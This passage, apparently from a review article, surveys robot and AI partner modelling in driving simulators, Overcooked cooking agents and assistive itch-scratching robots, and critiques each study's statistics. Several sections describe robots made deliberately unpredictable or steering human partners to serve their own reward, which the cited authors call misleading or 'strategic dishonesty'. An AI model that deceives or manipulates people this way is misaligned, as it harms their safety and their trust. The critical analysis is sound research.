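| LILI | Embedding predicted from the last interaction | One fixed rule for every partner | Single best guess |
| RILI | Embedding predicted from several interactions | Inferred for each partner, with no model of how the robot changes it | Best guess with a measure of uncertainty |
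| Full framework | The person's current strategy | Changes in response to the robot | Belief over all possible values |

The framework is very general, partly because φ can be anything from a simple rule to the weights of a neural network. Someone still has to decide what φ means in a given task. In one highway simulation, φ was whether the driver acted as leader or follower. The simulated driver started as a follower, became a leader if the robot had merged in front in more than three of the last six meetings, and went back to following after a crash. Over 100 meetings, a robot that planned with this φ slowed the driver more than the Stackelberg robot did and had fewer collisions. This is good evidence that modeling the right φ helps, but it doesn't show that a robot can discover what φ should be.

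Sagheb and colleagues also compared the framework with RILI's method in three simulated tasks, with 50 simulated partners per task and 100 interactions each. Both robots could see the partner's position, which usually revealed z, so the main difference was how they handled φ. The full framework influenced the partner more often in every task. The finding that learned latents lose influence over time therefore comes from simulated partners, while the finding about Stackelberg planning comes from real people.

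### What counts as influence

Robot behaviour counts as influence in this framework if it changes the person's policy and raises the robot's own expected reward. Both changes are relative to baseline policies, π⁰_R for the robot and π⁰_H for the person, and the formal definition applies only when each side's reward depends on what the other does. A robot that startles someone into changing lanes has influenced them in this sense only if doing so raises the robot's expected reward.

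Sagheb and colleagues define the person's policy as a function of everything that has happened so far. Under this definition, "yield to this car five times, then stop yielding" is a single policy, so a driver can follow the same policy throughout while the robot's influence rises and then disappears. It makes more sense to define the policy as the rule the person is following at the moment, π_H(s, z), so that influence means a change in z.

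Neither condition includes the person's own reward, so a robot can count as influential whether it gets a driver to avoid a crash or makes a driver late for work. In the driving experiments, the car's and the driver's interests were nearly opposite, because the car got more reward the slower the driver went. That reward included no speed limit, so the car gained by slowing even a driver who was already going slowly, although Sagheb and colleagues describe its aim as keeping drivers at a safe speed.

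### Keeping people guessing

The 2022 paper's solution to fading influence was to make the robot harder to predict. A driver who isn't sure whether a car will move out of the way has to be careful around it. The most successful version added a bonus to the robot's reward:

R_total = R_R + λ · H(b),

where b is the person's belief about whether the robot cares about avoiding a collision, H(b) is the *entropy* of that belief, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Entropy measures uncertainty, and for a yes-or-no question it is highest when both answers seem equally likely. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot may mislead people.

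In a test of this, 11 people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower while a drone kept crossing their path. One drone used Stackelberg planning and always yielded at the same distance. The other switched at random between yielding only when the person was very close and yielding from farther away. Each person met each drone 25 times. The unpredictable drone spent much less time backing up to let people through.

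As in the RILI studies, though, the test treats repeated encounters with the same person as independent, which gives it 327 degrees of freedom for 11 people. People seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the predictable drone, but that trend was not significant. The 2025 paper's only drone experiment is this same one, with the unpredictable drone now presented as a simplified version of the full framework.

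A separate study tested the full framework with 20 people in a driving simulator. Each person drove 30 times on a highway and 30 times through an intersection with each of three robot cars: one using Stackelberg planning, one using the same planning with random noise added to its movements, and one using the full framework. The third car slowed people the most in both settings. It also had fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection, but on the highway it had about as many as the car with added noise.

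People rated the full framework's car as less predictable than the other two, and said they had to change their own driving more because of it. Random noise did not have this effect, since a car that wobbles as it merges is still clearly moving into the driver's lane.

The driving results have the same statistical problem as the drone study, since the tests count the 600 encounters with each car in each setting instead of the 20 people. The tests also compare averages over all 30 encounters, so they show that the framework's car had more influence overall but don't directly show whether its influence faded more slowly. The survey had no questions about whether people trusted the car or would want to drive near it again.

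### A bluff that the driver knows about

Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025) point out in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* that making a robot unpredictable on purpose can be criticized as "a form of strategic dishonesty". They propose instead a car that announces its signalling rule in advance. When the car and a human driver reach an intersection at the same time, the car can nudge forward to suggest that it is about to go.

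In their simulation, the car intends to go 20% of the time. A driver who knows only this will assume that it is going to stop and will pull out without checking. The car therefore commits to a public rule: it will always nudge before going, and will also nudge on about 22% of the occasions when it plans to stop. After a nudge, the chance that it is really going is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.22) ≈ 0.53.

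The simulated driver gives this evidence a trust weight of 0.6 and their original estimate a weight of 0.4, so their new estimate is 0.6 × 0.53 + 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 0.40. With the penalty that Peng and colleagues set for a crash, 40% is just enough to make the driver wait until the way is clear. If the trust weight were below 0.25, no signal could raise the estimate to 40%.

In an hour of simulated traffic, drivers waited for a clear road at 38% of crossings and nobody crashed. A version that wrongly assumed complete trust nudged too little to persuade anyone, drove out anyway, and crashed at 20% of crossings.

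The rule is public, but each bluff still makes a driver wait when they could have gone. Peng and colleagues also assume that the car has the correct value for the driver's trust in it, and that this trust never changes. Drivers who keep waiting for a car that then stops would probably trust its nudges less, which is the kind of slow change that originally made influence fade. The study had no human participants.

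Most other recent work on influence doesn't deal with repeated encounters. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, let a robot influence a person only while it has a safe way to back out. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) describes a car that tests whether a driver is aggressive, neutral or cooperative during a single merge. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* assumes that the person's goal stays the same throughout an interaction. The thesis *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* leaves repeated interactions to future work. The gap extends beyond robots. Of 50 works on human-AI collaboration reviewed in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), 23 are single-shot designs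 in which neither side adapts, and only seven have both sides adapting to each other.

### How BAIT estimates what a driver expects

BAIT, from Mun and colleagues, does follow the same driver over many merges. It gives the framework's two variables specific meanings. The slow variable φ is the driver's belief that the robot will yield, from 0 (it will push in) to 1 (it will give way). The fast variable z is the driver's set of cost weights. Five costs enter the model, but only the weights on forward progress and collision avoidance adapt to the driver. The probability of an action a is

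π_H(a | s, z) ∝ exp(−η · zᵀc(s, a)),

where c lists the costs of the action and η says how reliably the driver picks the cheapest one. This is the noisily rational model again, with costs in place of rewards.

In this model, φ affects the driver's actions only through z, which puts more weight on progress when the driver expects the robot to yield. The robot observes only the driving, so it has to infer the weights first and then the belief that shaped them.

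It does this with a *particle filter*, which represents a belief as a collection of weighted guesses. BAIT's filter has two layers. The top layer holds 20 guesses about φ, each with 50 guesses about z in the layer below. At every time step, the filter moves all the guesses forward and reweights them using what the robot has just seen.

To move its guesses forward in time, the filter lets each guess about φ drift a little. Each one also has a 2% chance of jumping to a random value, in case the filter has settled on the wrong answer. Each guess about z moves halfway towards a target set by its φ, with some noise. For example, if the target weight on progress is 0.8 and the current guess is 0.4, the next guess will be around 0.6.

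The filter then reweights the guesses about z by how well they explain the driver's last five actions, with the most recent counting most. It uses two kinds of evidence to reweight the guesses about φ. One is how well the attached guesses about z explain the driving. The other comes from the positions of the cars. From the sideways gap and how fast it is closing, the robot calculates a number y for how strongly the scene suggests that it will yield. It keeps a running average of this number:

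b ← 0.75b + 0.25y.

If b is 0.8 and the robot starts to push in, so that y is 0.1, b falls to about 0.63 after one step and 0.49 after two. The filter then gives more weight to values of φ that fit b. It uses this evidence only when the cars are within 25 metres of each other and the robot is ahead.

The number b is calculated from where the cars are and an assumption about what a driver would conclude from that. It doesn't measure what the driver actually thinks, so a driver who was looking at the radio and missed the robot pushing in would get the same b as one who saw everything.

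### The price of being unpredictable

To plan, BAIT generates 100 possible sequences of actions, predicts five steps ahead for each, and scores the results. It heavily penalises any sequence that is too likely to cause a crash or fail to complete the merge. The remaining sequences compete partly on a cost that depends on the driver's predicted belief:

C = β · C_infl + (1 − β) · C_trust

C_infl = 0.8(1 − H(φ))² + 0.2φ²

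C_trust = 0.9H(φ)² + 0.1(1 − φ)²

H(φ), the entropy of the driver's belief, reaches its maximum of 1 when φ is 0.5. The car optimizes only for influence when β = 1 and only for trust when β = 0.

When the driver has no idea what the car will do, φ is 0.5, the influence cost is 0.05 and the trust cost is 0.93. If the driver is 90% sure that the car will yield, the influence cost rises to 0.39 and the trust cost falls to 0.20. The car therefore tries to keep the driver uncertain in influence mode, while in trust mode it tries to appear likely to yield. C_trust does not measure trust itself; Mun and colleagues assume that being transparent earns trust, and they later test that assumption with a questionnaire.

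The adaptive mode switches to influence mode when fewer than 60% of its last five merges succeeded or φ is above 0.7, and back to trust mode when neither condition holds.

Simulated drivers made the most progress, and so blocked the most merges, against the trust mode and ordinary Stackelberg planning. The influence mode limited their progress as much as a Stackelberg planner with an entropy bonus did. The adaptive mode's results fell between those of these two groups.

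Mun and colleagues also simulated a car that was meant to be predictable and assertive. Drivers made about as much progress against it (1,963) as against the trust mode (1,958), and more than against the influence mode (1,534). They conclude that influence depends on predictability and not on whether the driver expects the car to push in. But a rule in the simulation all but guaranteed this result. The simulated driver turned aggressive whenever the entropy of its belief stayed below 0.70 for several steps (φ above about 0.81 or below about 0.19). Even a simulated driver who was certain that the car would push in therefore became aggressive, whereas a real one might well brake.

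### Thirty drivers, sixty merges each

The study with people used the same simulator, with a steering wheel and pedals. Thirty people each drove through 20 merges in a row with each of the three modes, in a balanced order. They made the most progress against the trust mode, and their progress increased over the 20 merges as they learned that the car would let them past. They made significantly less progress against the adaptive mode. Their progress did not differ significantly between the adaptive and influence modes, although this doesn't prove the two were equally effective.

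People then rated each car on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Median rating | Trust mode | Adaptive mode | Influence mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the car to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Felt comfortable driving alongside it | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Felt tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Could anticipate what it would do | 6 | 4 | Not reported |

The adaptive car earned significantly more trust than the influence car and held drivers back about as well, which is a useful improvement over being unpredictable all the time. But its median trust rating of 3 is below the middle of the scale, so the typical driver still leaned towards not trusting it. On the question about tension, people found it about as unpleasant as the influence car. Mun and colleagues describe the adaptive mode as preserving trust, which is true only compared with the influence mode.

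The study also doesn't show whether people trusted the trust-mode car because they could predict it or because it let them win, since both were true of the car. The table-carrying experiments suggest that winning matters, since people who held out and saw the robot give in trusted it more afterwards. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having people drive with a car that always pushes in and makes this obvious from the start. Mun and colleagues simulated a car like this but didn't try it with people. If drivers trusted it, the conflict between influence and trust would be much less serious than it looks here.

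The researchers also ran the adaptive mode on a real vehicle, a small electric Polaris GEM, which merged ten times in front of a second GEM driven by a person. The person kept yielding. This shows that the method runs fast enough for a real car, but it is weak evidence of how other drivers would react.

### Checking a belief against the model that produced it

BAIT plans using its estimate of φ, what the driver believes, so the estimate needs to be accurate. In simulation, the researchers could compare it with the true value because they had programmed the driver. But they updated the simulated driver's φ with the same running average b that the filter uses as evidence, so the filter already contained the formula for the quantity it was estimating. The test of z was harder because the simulated driver's weights could jump suddenly in ways that the filter doesn't model.

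A real driver's true φ cannot be observed directly, and Mun and colleagues explain that the driver's actions alone are not enough to recover it uniquely. For example, in their model, a relaxed driver who expects the car to yield and a hurried one who expects it to push in may put the same weight on progress. They would then drive identically, with the same z but opposite values of φ. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same kind of ambiguity.

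The researchers therefore constructed reference labels for the real drivers after the experiment. For each recorded drive, they searched for the values of z and φ that minimised

Σₜ [ −log π_H(aₜ | sₜ, zₜ) + λ_z‖zₜ − z_tgt(φₜ)‖² + λ_φ(φₜ − bₜ)² + C_smooth ].

The first term favors values of z that explain what the driver did. The second keeps z close to the target that the model assigns to each φ, the third keeps φ close to b, and the last penalizes sudden changes. The filter already uses the same noisily rational driver, the same targets and the same running average. The labels and the filter's outputs are therefore estimates of nearly the same thing, based on the same data and assumptions.

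The filter's estimates agreed very closely with the labels for real drivers, with a mean squared error between 0.01 and 0.02 on z and between 0.02 and 0.05 on φ. For simulated drivers, whose true values the researchers had set, the error on z was higher, between 0.04 and 0.09. This is probably because the simulated drivers sometimes broke the model's assumptions, whereas the labels for real drivers had those assumptions built in.

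The agreement is a good check on the calculation. The filter works in real time, with a limited number of guesses and no data on what happens next, yet it gets close to what a slower search finds with the whole recording. But if real drivers don't form expectations the way b assumes, the filter and the labels will both be wrong and still agree.

The tests of BAIT's forecasts are more independent because they compare predicted positions with where the cars went. The errors were similar across all three modes, and between real and simulated drivers. This supports interpreting z and φ as a predictive state, though Mun and colleagues don't report how well a simpler method would have done, such as assuming that the driver keeps a constant speed.

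Researchers could also test φ more directly by asking drivers "Will this car let you go first?" before some of the merges. The questionnaire asked people whether they could anticipate the car, but not what they expected it to do. Their answers to the new question would measure their beliefs independently of the model. If φ tracked those answers, including those of drivers who had misread the car's last move, there would be much better grounds for calling φ a belief.

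## Cooking games with unfamiliar partners

In *Overcooked*, a video game about running a busy kitchen, an agent may have only a minute with someone it has never met, whereas the car in the BAIT study had 20 merges in a row to learn what a driver expected. Researchers use a simplified version of the game, which Micah Carroll and colleagues released in 2019, to test how well agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners. Two chefs move around a small grid, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery adds to the players' shared score.

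The agents are software, not robots. People play with a keyboard, and when the two chefs collide they lose only a little time, so the game provides no evidence about physical contact or safety. But like the drilling robot, the agent has to work out from its partner's actions which jobs the partner will do, so that it can do the others.

### Learning strategies from recorded games

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* introduces TALENTS, an agent that learns without human data to play a harder version of the game, with two recipes, three cooking stations and orders that expire. For the version that later played with people, the researchers first trained 24 software agents, each with its own bonuses and penalties, then recorded several hundred games between software agents. One agent might gain 20 points for washing a plate, while another might lose 30.

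A *variational autoencoder* learns strategies from these recordings. It is an encoder and decoder like LILI's, except that the encoder outputs a probability distribution over embeddings instead of a single one. The encoder reads 50 steps of an agent's play, τ, and outputs a distribution q over z, a list of eight numbers. The decoder takes a sample of z and the agent's current view of the kitchen, o, and predicts the agent's next 50 actions. Training maximises

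𝔼[ log p(next actions | z, o) ] − β · KL( q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I) ).

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the embeddings close to a standard bell curve, as in RILI, so that points between the recorded strategies are more likely to decode into sensible play.

The researchers then grouped the embeddings with K-means, an algorithm that gathers points around a chosen number of averages. They chose the number with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer each point is to its own cluster than to the nearest other one. In a kitchen called Open, this gave 11 clusters, and an agent trained with 11 clusters also scored highest in simulated games, at 866. But dividing partners into groups didn't always help. An agent with a single cluster scored 651, about the same as one with 16 (649) and slightly more than one with four (620).

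Finally, TALENTS trains one cooperator that can adjust its play for each cluster. In every training game, the program picks a cluster, samples a z from it and uses the decoder to choose the partner's actions. For each cluster, the cooperator learns a separate list of numbers that makes some of its own actions more likely and others less likely. With a partner who washes plates, for example, it might learn to do more of the chopping. Each simulated partner keeps the same z for the whole game, so the cooperator can learn to respond to a partner's strategy but not to change it.

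### Keeping up with a change of strategy

TALENTS identifies a new person's strategy by using each cluster to predict their next action and keeping track of which cluster predicts best. It doesn't run the encoder on the person's play because people play differently from the software agents, which can make the embeddings unreliable.

It does this with *fixed share*, an algorithm from 1998 that treats the K clusters as competing experts. Each has a weight w_c, which starts at 1/K. After the partner takes action a, the agent updates the weights in two steps:

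w̃_c = w_c · p(a | z_c, o)^η / Σⱼ wⱼ · p(a | zⱼ, o)^η

w_c ← (1 − α) · w̃_c + α/K.

The first step raises the weight of clusters that gave the action a high probability. With η = 1, this step would be Bayes' rule, but TALENTS uses η = 0.2, so each action changes the weights less. The second step takes a fraction α of the total weight and shares it equally among the clusters, which is like assuming the partner sometimes picks a new strategy at random. The agent then plays its response to the cluster with the largest weight.

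Suppose there are two clusters, "cook" and "washer", and the partner spends the first 50 actions cooking. The "cook" cluster gives each of these actions a probability of 0.8, and the "washer" cluster gives each 0.4. Without sharing (α = 0), "cook" would then have 99.9% of the weight. If the partner started washing, with the probabilities reversed, it would take another 50 actions for the two weights to become equal. With α at 0.4, the value TALENTS uses, the weight on "cook" never rises above about 55%. It falls to 51% after the first washing action and 49% after the second, at which point the agent changes its response.

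The disadvantage is a very short memory. Each update moves every weight 40% of the way back towards an equal share, so only 8% of a cluster's lead remains after five uninformative actions. A cook who stops briefly to rinse a plate could then look like a washer.

The researchers tested the sharing step by switching simulated partners halfway through a game. The version without sharing failed to update its estimate and scored lower in the second half. This is good evidence that sharing helps update the estimate when a partner's strategy changes suddenly.

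Fixed share also has a mathematical guarantee that its total loss will stay close to that of the best sequence of experts with a limited number of switches. The researchers take this to mean that, with a new kind of partner, TALENTS will do no worse than if it had played its best response to the most similar strategy it knows. But the loss measures how well the agent predicts its partner's actions, not how many dishes they deliver together. The guarantee also requires a well-chosen α, which should be far below 0.4 for a partner who changes strategy once in a game of 2,400 steps.

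### TALENTS with human players

In an online study, 119 people each played three four-minute games, one with each of three agents. The agents were TALENTS, GAMMA (an earlier method with a similar generative model) and BR (which had trained directly against the software population). The researchers slowed all three to human speed. Teams scored significantly more with TALENTS than with either of the others. The test appears to count each person once, unlike the tests in several of the robot studies. Its degrees of freedom correspond to 86 people after the researchers removed inactive players.

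The ratings were less decisive. People found TALENTS more fluent and trustworthy than BR, but its ratings were not significantly higher than GAMMA's. An earlier version of the paper, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), concludes that participants preferred TALENTS to the baselines on both measures, which is a stronger claim than these tests support.

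Nobody played with the version without the sharing step, so the study can't show whether tracking changes of strategy is what helped people. Training a separate response to each cluster might have been enough.

With simulated partners, TALENTS scored lower than BR (57 against 79) in a kitchen called Forced Coordination, where a counter separates the two chefs and neither can make a soup alone. In the Open kitchen, TALENTS was far ahead (842 against 470). The researchers suggest that TALENTS did worse in Forced Coordination because it practised with many unskilled partners, who leave the agent with very little reward to learn from in that kitchen.

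### Generating partners to practise with

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMMA, which also trains a variational autoencoder on recorded games but uses z only to create practice partners. Before each training game, GAMMA samples a new z from the bell curve, and the decoder plays as that partner, which may combine habits from several recorded players. The cooperator isn't given z, so it has to learn a way of playing that works across partners. When Liang and colleagues did give it z, it learned faster at first, but its performance later fell.

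They also used a small number of human games to make the practice partners more like people. They fine-tuned the model on these games, encoded them, and recentred the bell curve on the average embedding.

Eighty people then played one-minute games with nine agents in two kitchens. In the second kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, players can make either onion or tomato soup, and adding the wrong ingredient can ruin a dish. These are some of the average scores:

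| How the agent trained | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| With a varied software population (MEP) | 76 | 64 |
| With partners generated from that population | 81 | 88 |
| With a model that imitates human play | 54 | 85 |
| With partners generated from human play | 60 | 78 |
| With generated partners adjusted towards human play | 91 | 93 |

The rise from 64 to 88 is large, and the adjusted version had the highest average in both kitchens. But the benefit wasn't consistent, although Liang and colleagues describe it that way. The rise from 76 to 81 was not significant, and neither was the adjusted version's lead over the imitation-trained agent in the second kitchen (93 against 85). As in the RILI studies, the tests probably counted each person more than once, since the lowest p-value is about 10⁻¹¹³.

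*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GOAT, a method that makes the choice of practice partners less random. It searches the space of z for partners who score well with a copy of themselves but badly with the agent. If it looked only for low scores with the agent, it would favour partners who do nothing. With 40 human players, GOAT scored 38% more than the previous best method in Multi-strategy Counter, but the difference in Counter Circuit was not significant.

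### Blocking the way to the onions

TALENTS and GAMMA adapt to their partners. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) had earlier trained agents to change what people do, in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recordings, here of people playing with each other, so the agent doesn't need to practise on people or in a simulator. Their algorithm estimates the long-term reward of each action and lowers its estimates for actions that the recordings don't support.

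The agent can still discover behaviour that nobody in the recordings showed. A player in one game might put a plate down on a counter by mistake, and a player in another might pick up a nearby plate and use it to serve the soup. The agent can combine these and learn to leave a plate beside someone so that they will serve. In one game with a person, the partner dropped the onion they were holding and used the plate to serve the soup.

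A second version adds a partner latent, z. An encoder takes the last four states of the game and outputs z as eight numbers, which can change at any time, unlike LILI's latent. A decoder must then use z alone to predict which of six actions the person will take next. Because the decoder isn't given the state of the kitchen, z has to contain enough information to predict, for example, a step to the left. This makes z more like a forecast of the next move than a description of a lasting strategy.

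Hong and colleagues tested this version in two kitchens where soups made only from tomatoes earned double. They trained it on 20 recorded games per kitchen. In each game, one player knew about the bonus, and the other knew only that they were missing some information. The agent learned to stand between its partner and the onions, then return to its own work once the partner headed for the tomatoes.

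Ten people played 30 games with each agent in each kitchen. Teams with the latent agent outscored both teams with an offline version of LILI and teams whose agent had the same recent history but no separately trained z. To check that people's behaviour was responsible for the differences, the researchers paired the agents with a scripted partner who always picked onions, and the differences largely disappeared. The test is useful because an agent that was simply better at cooking should also have done better with the scripted partner.

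Their other evidence of successful influence is weaker. Rewards were higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, but the pots are empty at the start, so the first soup takes a while, and people also get better as they play.

In the merging study, the driver lost progress when the car succeeded in influencing them, whereas here both players gain points. Still, blocking someone's path works whether they had overlooked the tomatoes or just liked making onion soup, and z doesn't distinguish between these two cases. Hong and colleagues call influence "a double-edged sword", particularly when an agent doesn't know what people value.

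### What a cluster of players has in common

When partners share a score, two people can play very differently and still want the same thing. One person might fetch onions because the onions are nearby, and another because they haven't learned how to serve. Liang and colleagues suggest that z could represent a person's style, skill or reaction speed. In their study, about half the participants described themselves as novices at Overcooked, and scores rose over successive games. Someone's z could therefore change a lot within an hour because they had learned the controls.

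Whether partners fall into distinct types can also depend on the kitchen. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) found distinct clusters of play styles among software partners in the Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit kitchens, but much more uniform behaviour in three others. A person who changed kitchens might therefore no longer fit a clear type, even if what they wanted stayed the same.

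However, players who share a score can still care how they earn it. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people playing with an AI tended to deliver the dishes and leave the onions to their partner, although this made no visible difference to the team's performance. They may have enjoyed delivering, or they may have done it because the agent kept going for the onions. A record of who delivered what isn't enough to tell which.

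Zhao and colleagues fitted a reward to each cluster of players in their cooking study. If players in different clusters wanted different things, these rewards should have differed. The researchers suspect that the rewards were often nearly the same, which would explain why their adaptive agent often did no better than the ordinary one. They attribute this to the reward's features, such as placing an onion in a pot or serving a soup. Every successful team has to do these things, so the features may have been unable to capture differences in preference even where they existed.

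TALENTS allows a better test of this, because its 24 original agents had different rewards. Comparing those rewards with the clusters would show whether agents rewarded for washing plates were grouped together. The researchers instead judged the clusters by how well separated they were and how well the resulting agent scored. Even if the clusters matched the rewards, a person might be placed in the plate-washing cluster just because they were standing near the sink.

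That person also might not belong in any of the clusters. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that models trained on human games did not cover everything real players did. In Liang and colleagues' study, one software population had never learned to use tomatoes, and neither had the partners generated from it. Fixed share always has a leading cluster, so an agent that had never met a tomato cook would still classify one as some kind of onion cook.

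The clusters can still be useful for prediction. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that, in all five standard kitchens, agents that predicted their human partner's behaviour scored higher on average than a version that didn't. If the agent expects its partner to deliver a finished soup, it can start on the next one. Researchers also tend to test partner models by how well they predict. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), for example, uses an agent's accuracy in predicting its partner's actions as a proxy for what it has learned about the partner.

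### Asking the players

None of these studies systematically compared learned clusters with what players said they were doing. The TALENTS questionnaire covered workload, trust and how well the team worked together, but not the player's own strategy. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) examined whether people followed a variety of conventions, but it used a classifier to identify which convention their play resembled.

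The nearest attempt is *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment* (Chang, Jensen and colleagues, 2024). Fourteen people each played ten games of a modified Overcooked, controlling both the chef and a waiter who takes orders. An encoder that was not given the players' identities mapped each game to a point, and the researchers grouped the points into three clusters. Thirteen of the 14 people had at least half of their games in one cluster. The other person's games were spread almost evenly across the clusters, and this person said they had tried to vary their strategy.

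The remark fits the clusters well, but it came from only one player. The threshold of half is also easy to reach. If each game had fallen into a cluster at random, in proportion to the clusters' sizes, about 11 of the 14 people would still have reached it. The best evidence that the clusters capture personal habits comes from individual players, such as one who had nine of ten games in the same cluster.

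Asking everyone how they play might not settle the matter, because people often can't describe it. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) asked 150 people for their strategy after a card game that depended on timing. Most of those who described one were vague or appealed to intuition ("Just try to play my cards when it felt right"), and 36 wrote "NA". But some reported things that would be hard to infer from their moves, such as pausing between cards to get their partner to slow down.

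Recording what people say during the game may work better than asking them afterwards. *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* describes a study of human pairs in a similar cooking game, which analyses their behaviour and communication together. A player who says "I'll do the onions, you're closer to the plates" is explaining their role by their partner's position rather than by a preference for onions.

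Researchers can also change the game so that players who want different things make different choices. In the version used by *Culturally-attuned AI*, the two chefs have separate scores, and either can pass onions to the other across a counter, which takes time away from making their own soup. Inverse reinforcement learning can use this choice as some evidence of how much a player cares about the other's score, which can't be inferred from a game where both players always receive the same points.

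## Care robots and users with different physical abilities

In the cooking games, players who left the onions to their partner could have fetched the onions themselves. Someone who needs help with bathing or scratching an itch may not have that choice. They might keep an arm still because they are comfortable, because moving it hurts, or because they can't move it. Each case calls for different help, but all three can look the same to a robot that only sees the arm.

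*Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) trains a robot to help people with partial use of their arms, such as some people with spinal cord injuries or multiple sclerosis. In the main task, a person has an itch somewhere on their right arm, and a robot arm mounted on their wheelchair has to scratch it. The robot has to work out where the itch is from how the person moves.

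### Simulating the patients

A robot can't safely learn this by trial and error on patients, so all the users in the study were simulated. The researchers created them by *co-optimisation*, which trains a policy for the person and a policy for the robot together. In simplified form, both learn to maximise

Σₜ [ R(sₜ, a_H, a_R) − κ‖a_H‖² ],

where R is their shared reward for scratching the itch, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and κ is a penalty on the person's movement. Changing the itch position and κ produces different users. Those with a higher κ make smaller, steadier movements, and are more likely to hold out the itchy spot for the robot than to scratch it themselves.

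The researchers then froze these simulated people and trained a new robot to help them. They also kept the robot policies trained during co-optimisation, which had been given the itch's location, as experts for the new robot to copy.

This is a convenient way to get varied users, but κ is a strange model of impairment because it penalises movement without making any movement impossible. Someone with a weak arm and someone with a strong arm who hates moving it could have the same κ, so the simulation turns a difference in ability into something like a preference. The simulated people also practised with a robot that was given the location of their itch, and real patients may not move in such helpful ways.

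### Predicting the next movement

The method is called PALM (Prediction-based Assistive Latent eMbedding). Its encoder reads the last four time steps and outputs z, a list of four numbers. A decoder then has to predict the person's next movement from z. Training minimises

L_pred = ‖Dec(z) − a_H‖² + c · KL( q(z) ‖ N(0, I) ).

The first term is the prediction error, and the second is the bell-curve penalty from RILI and TALENTS, applied to q(z), the distribution that the encoder outputs. The robot's policy takes z as an input and learns at the same time as the encoder, partly from reward and partly by copying the experts.

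LILI and RILI train their latents to predict rewards, which a care robot receives only in simulation. In someone's home, it has no measure of how well it has scratched an itch. It can still observe how the person moves, so PALM can keep training its encoder and decoder with each new user. PALM collects 25 short attempts, about 150 seconds in total, then takes one to five small steps to reduce L_pred. It keeps the version of the encoder and decoder with the lowest error and leaves the policy unchanged.

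The latent z mixes what the person wants with how they move, because both the itch position and κ affect the next movement and nothing in the training makes z store them separately. Still, z more plausibly represents something the person wants than LILI's latent did in air hockey. Here the robot and the person share a reward, and the robot learns from experts that knew where the itch was, so a z that reveals the itch's position helps the robot do well.

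### What happened with unfamiliar users

To test PALM on people unlike those in training, the researchers divided the arm into four areas, trained the robot on itches in three of them, and tested it on the fourth. They did this with itches along a line, itches anywhere on the arm, and itches anywhere on the arm with three levels of κ. They also used a simpler reaching task, in which the robot must push a person to a hidden target and infer the target's direction from how the person pushes back.

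These are the average rewards, scaled against a robot that knew the hidden information:

| Task | PALM, familiar users | PALM, unfamiliar users | PALM, unfamiliar users after adjustment | Recurrent network, unfamiliar users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Itches along a line | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Itches anywhere | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Itches anywhere, three values of κ | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

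The recurrent network reads the same kind of history but has no separate latent. The other baselines were a feed-forward network, LILI, RILI and two versions of RMA. RMA, a method from walking robots, learns to estimate known parameters of the environment, which here were either the itch's coordinates or a label for each simulated person. He and colleagues report that PALM did better than all of them with unfamiliar users. RILI and the feed-forward network were the strongest baselines when the itches lay along a line, but got worse as the users became more varied.

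PALM does much better than the recurrent network, but it's less clear that predicting movements is the reason. When the researchers removed only the prediction loss, the reward for unfamiliar users was 0.50 with itches along a line and 0.25 in the hardest task, almost the same as PALM's before adjustment. The adjustment added between 0.01 and 0.05, about as much as results varied across three training runs. Training the encoder first and then freezing it, instead of training it alongside the robot's policy, lowered the reward far more, to 0.21, 0.15 and 0.11 in the three itch tasks.

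The last row of the table is the most relevant to differences in ability. Varying κ lowered PALM's reward from 0.58 to 0.34 even with familiar users. The "unfamiliar" users had itches in new places but no new impairments, because the same three values of κ appeared in training. The study therefore doesn't test how well PALM would work for someone who moves much less than anyone it trained with.

In a second task, the robot had to wash a patch of skin on the forearm of someone lying in bed. PALM again did best with unfamiliar users, but by a smaller margin. The researchers suggest that a robot could succeed here just by keeping in contact with the forearm, if the person turned their arm to help.

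A follow-up by He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, was less encouraging. They trained simulated people to make a scratching robot fail while still moving as naturally as possible. On their robustness score, where lower is better, PALM got 0.668, slightly worse than ordinary reinforcement learning at 0.630, although they wrote that existing robustness methods improved on ordinary reinforcement learning. With the usual simulated person, PALM succeeded 95% of the time and ordinary reinforcement learning 100%. Eight people also tried the task in virtual reality, but with robots trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, so this didn't test PALM with real users.

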